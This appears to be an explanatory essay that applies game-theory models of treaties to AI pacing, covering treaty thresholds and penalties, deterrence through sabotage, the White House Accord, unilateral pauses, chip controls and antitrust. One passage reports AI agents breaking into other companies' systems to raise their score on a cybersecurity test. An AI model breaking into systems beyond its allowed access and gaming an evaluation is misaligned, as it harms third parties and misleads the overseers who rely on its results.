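Many treaties take effect only once a set number of states has ratified them. If the ten-state treaty required all ten, each state would get 7.5 by joining and 0 by staying out, so all would have a reason to join. But if one state held out, the other nine could still get 6.5 each by going ahead without it, and the holdout would get 9. A state that expects the others to lower the threshold will therefore stay out. Barrett notes that most treaties have more members than they require, which suggests that thresholds mainly help states coordinate and do less to deter free riders.

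Penalties on outsiders work more directly. An outsider loses 1.5 by joining, however many members the treaty has, so any penalty above 1.5 makes joining worthwhile. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricts trade between members and non-members, and nearly every country has joined. Kyoto had no such penalty. Barrett cautions that Montreal was also an easier case, because rich countries gained so much from banning the chemicals that they would have done so alone.

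Members usually lose something when they penalise outsiders. Suppose each member loses 0.2 per outsider. Three members facing seven outsiders would lose 1.4 each, far more than the 0.5 they each gain from their treaty, whereas nine members facing one outsider would lose only 0.2 each. Penalties are therefore more credible once most states have joined, and a high threshold can help a treaty reach that point.

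Members can also pay outsiders to join. A fourth state needs 1.5 to join, and its restraint is worth 1 to each of the first three, so they can pay it 0.5 each and still gain. But once the fourth state has joined, an original member can get 3 instead of 1 by leaving, because the other three can carry on without it. Payments therefore enlarge the treaty only if the paying members have bound themselves to stay.

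All of this assumes that everyone can see who is holding back. In a full treaty, a state that secretly carries on gets 9 instead of 7.5, a gain of 1.5. As with the fines on overfishing, the penalty has to be larger if detection is uncertain. If inspectors catch a third of violations, it has to be above 4.5. They also have to catch a violation before the state builds a system powerful enough to let it ignore the penalty.

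### Ten equal states and a few unequal ones

Barrett assumes identical states, but the states that matter for AI differ, and their inequality can encourage restraint. Suppose two of the ten gain 3 from every act of restraint instead of 1, perhaps because they have the most to lose from a disaster. Each of them holds back even if nobody else does, because it gains 3 and gives up only 2.5. Each would also gain by paying the other eight to hold back, because that costs about 1.5 per state and brings in 3.

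It can also make a treaty fail. If the leading state loses 12 by restraining itself, because it gives up its lead, it ends up at −2 under full membership, compared with 9 if it stays out. The other nine would have to pay it 11 to join, but its restraint is worth only 9 to them.

The benefits of a treaty may not grow steadily with each state that joins. The world gets most of the benefit when nine states out of ten cut pollution, but if nine out of ten stop working on superintelligence, the tenth may still cause the disaster. Suppose each state gets 10 if all of them hold back and nothing otherwise. A state that leaves gives up its own net gain of 7.5 and ends everyone else's, so full membership is stable unless a state thinks finishing first is worth more than 7.5. Stability therefore depends on the disputed question of whether racing is in a state's own interest.

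The most hopeful difference is that there are few serious competitors. In Barrett's model, two states can always sustain full cooperation. If only the United States and China could build superintelligence, a treaty between them might be enough, at least until others caught up.

### Proposals for a halt, a national project and deterrence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, also at the institute, had earlier compared four paths for AI governance in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The draft treaty is close to a detailed version of the path they preferred, "Off Switch and Halt". In another of the four, states deter each other by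 threatening sabotage, an idea that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang developed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

| Path | What it limits | Who has to take part | How others check | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, as in the draft treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China, then others | They track chips and verify what the chips do | Trade penalties and, as a last resort, action to disable their facilities |
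| US national project | Other countries' AI, once the US has won | The United States | Intelligence agencies watch rivals | The US uses its lead to stop them |
| Light regulation | Very little | Nobody | Companies test and report | Ordinary domestic penalties |
| Threat of sabotage | Any state's attempt to dominate through AI | No one signs, but rivals need the means to attack | Spies watch rivals | Cyberattacks, then physical attacks |

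The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require states to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A fixed limit on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, then after four years a permitted run can do what once took 81 times as much compute. The treaty would therefore also restrict the research behind these improvements, through legal bans and several kinds of verification. This makes it more intrusive, since inspectors would have to check what researchers are working on as well as count chips. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up benefits from AI, ends the US lead and could expose secrets to inspectors, but they consider a race more dangerous. They also acknowledge that the political will for the plan does not yet exist.

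A US national project does not need other countries to sign a treaty. Its critics expect it to provoke the race it is meant to win, and to leave one government, or an AI that nobody controls, with too much power. Its defenders reply that if somebody is going to win, it should be a democracy. In the race model, the project is fairly safe only if its lead is large. Light regulation lets the benefits of AI continue and allows governments to tighten the rules when they know more, but it does not change the owners' incentives to race, and governments may learn what they need to know too late.

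Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To see when the threat is credible, suppose A races while B holds back, which would leave B with 0. B can sabotage A's project and bring both back to 1, but with probability w the attack starts a war that leaves each with −10. B gains by attacking if

(1 − w) − 10w > 0,

so if the risk of war is below about 9%. If A expects the attack, it can get no more than 1 by racing, and it does better to hold back and get 2.

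The main objection is that the attacks least likely to start a war are also the least likely to stop a well-protected project. B must also notice the project in time, which is hard when a company is improving its software inside existing data centres, because spies can see little of that work. Supporters reply that sabotage can begin with covert cyberattacks, that large data centres are hard to hide or defend, and that B doesn't have to be certain of success to make racing not worth the risk. Deterrence and treaties can also support each other. A state that fears sabotage has more reason to accept inspectors, who can show its rivals that there is nothing to attack.

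### The White House Accord

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for setting a deliberate pace. That month, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training after its agents broke into other companies' systems to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) described those agents as sacrificing themselves for their group's success, an example of how cooperation among agents can itself be dangerous.

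Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published that essay on September 12. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed obstacles, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump.

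On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

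The White House published the Accord's first deadlines on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. As of December 6, there was no published deadline for the auditors to finish.

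The Accord limits very little compared with the draft treaty. It sets no pace, has no Chinese members, and states no penalty for missing a deadline. Each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments of this kind and would benefit from stricter requirements. Still, any later agreement on pace would need an auditor who knows what a company is doing. Anthropic has gone further by starting work with embedded evaluators, which Amodei considers the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

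States have made less progress towards agreements on AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents. A hotline might prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a conflict, but it would not limit either country's AI.

### Slowing down alone

In the ten-state example, a state that holds back alone loses 1.5. Anthropic has held back in a similar way. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 30 announcement that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

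The delay may hurt Anthropic and still do little for everyone else. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and favours a pause, so he has little reason to understate the benefits of a slowdown.

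Amodei also proposed a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

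These are Lifland's median estimates, and they assume that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated similar delays to superintelligence, with 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is only weak confirmation. They attribute the short delays to researchers continuing to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two.

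There are better arguments for going first than the days gained. Amodei believes that good practices spread through a "race to the top", because recruits and customers reward them and other companies then copy them. In the ten-state example, a reward greater than 1.5 would make restraint worthwhile. Amodei's evidence is mostly Anthropic's own hiring experience, and his claim is more plausible for safety tests than for a long delay that lets a rival release a better model.

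Going first can also open negotiations. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and says little about needing an international agreement. Lifland thinks safety will take many years, far longer than the US lead, so a slowdown in one country would have to end before the work was done. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good.

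### Chip controls as pressure on outsiders

The United States puts the most pressure on China, its main rival, by limiting access to advanced chips. A recent control, described in the first section, covered foreign customers who rent data-centre capacity as well as those who buy chips. Amodei's plan would keep such controls while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety.

Chip controls resemble the trade penalties in the Montreal Protocol, except that a country could escape Montreal's penalties by joining. No AI treaty exists that China could join to get the chips. The controls may slow China down, but they give it no reason to limit its own AI development. They would give it one if the United States offered to relax them in return for verified limits.

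In the race model, controls can help or harm in the meantime. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6. If controls only widen the lead to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.8. If they also raise enmity to 0.8, it falls to 0.5, which is lower than before the controls. The lead also helps only if the company or state that has it uses it to improve safety. The leader in the model always does this, but a real leader may prefer to stay as far ahead as possible.

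### May rivals lawfully agree to slow down?

Companies that agree to release weaker products, or to release products later, risk breaking antitrust law, which protects customers from cartels. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence includes the chief executives' public statements of September 12. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

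Amodei had seen the difficulty coming. His essay said that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support.

US courts judge many agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits to competition. Safety is hard to account for under that test. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. An agreement to slow AI down because competition makes it unsafe seems to rest on a similar argument.

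In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether it would challenge a plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion. One expert cited the engineers' case and warned that if safety could excuse harm to competition, other social goals might soon be accepted as excuses too. Another noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out. The Chamber is a business lobby, but others also oppose an exemption. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the AI companies' request for one a ruse.

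It is reasonable to be suspicious of an agreement among AI companies to slow development because, like a cartel, it gives customers less for their money. It differs from a cartel if it lowers a risk to customers and everyone else. But a court may not count that benefit, and companies that profit from the delay are poor judges of it.

Companies therefore have more room to cooperate on how to make AI safe than on how fast to build it. They could share methods for testing models or write common standards through a standards body, as one of the Chamber's experts suggested. The Accord seems less exposed for the same reason, since it covers teams, audits and boards but lets each company set its own pace.

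Governments can avoid most of the problem by setting the pace themselves. If Congress required a 60-day waiting period, every company in the United States would have to observe it, without needing any agreement with its rivals. The same law could implement a treaty, with domestic regulators making companies follow what the states had promised each other. It would also remove a company's fear that a domestic rival will overtake it during the wait, but not its fear that a Chinese rival will.
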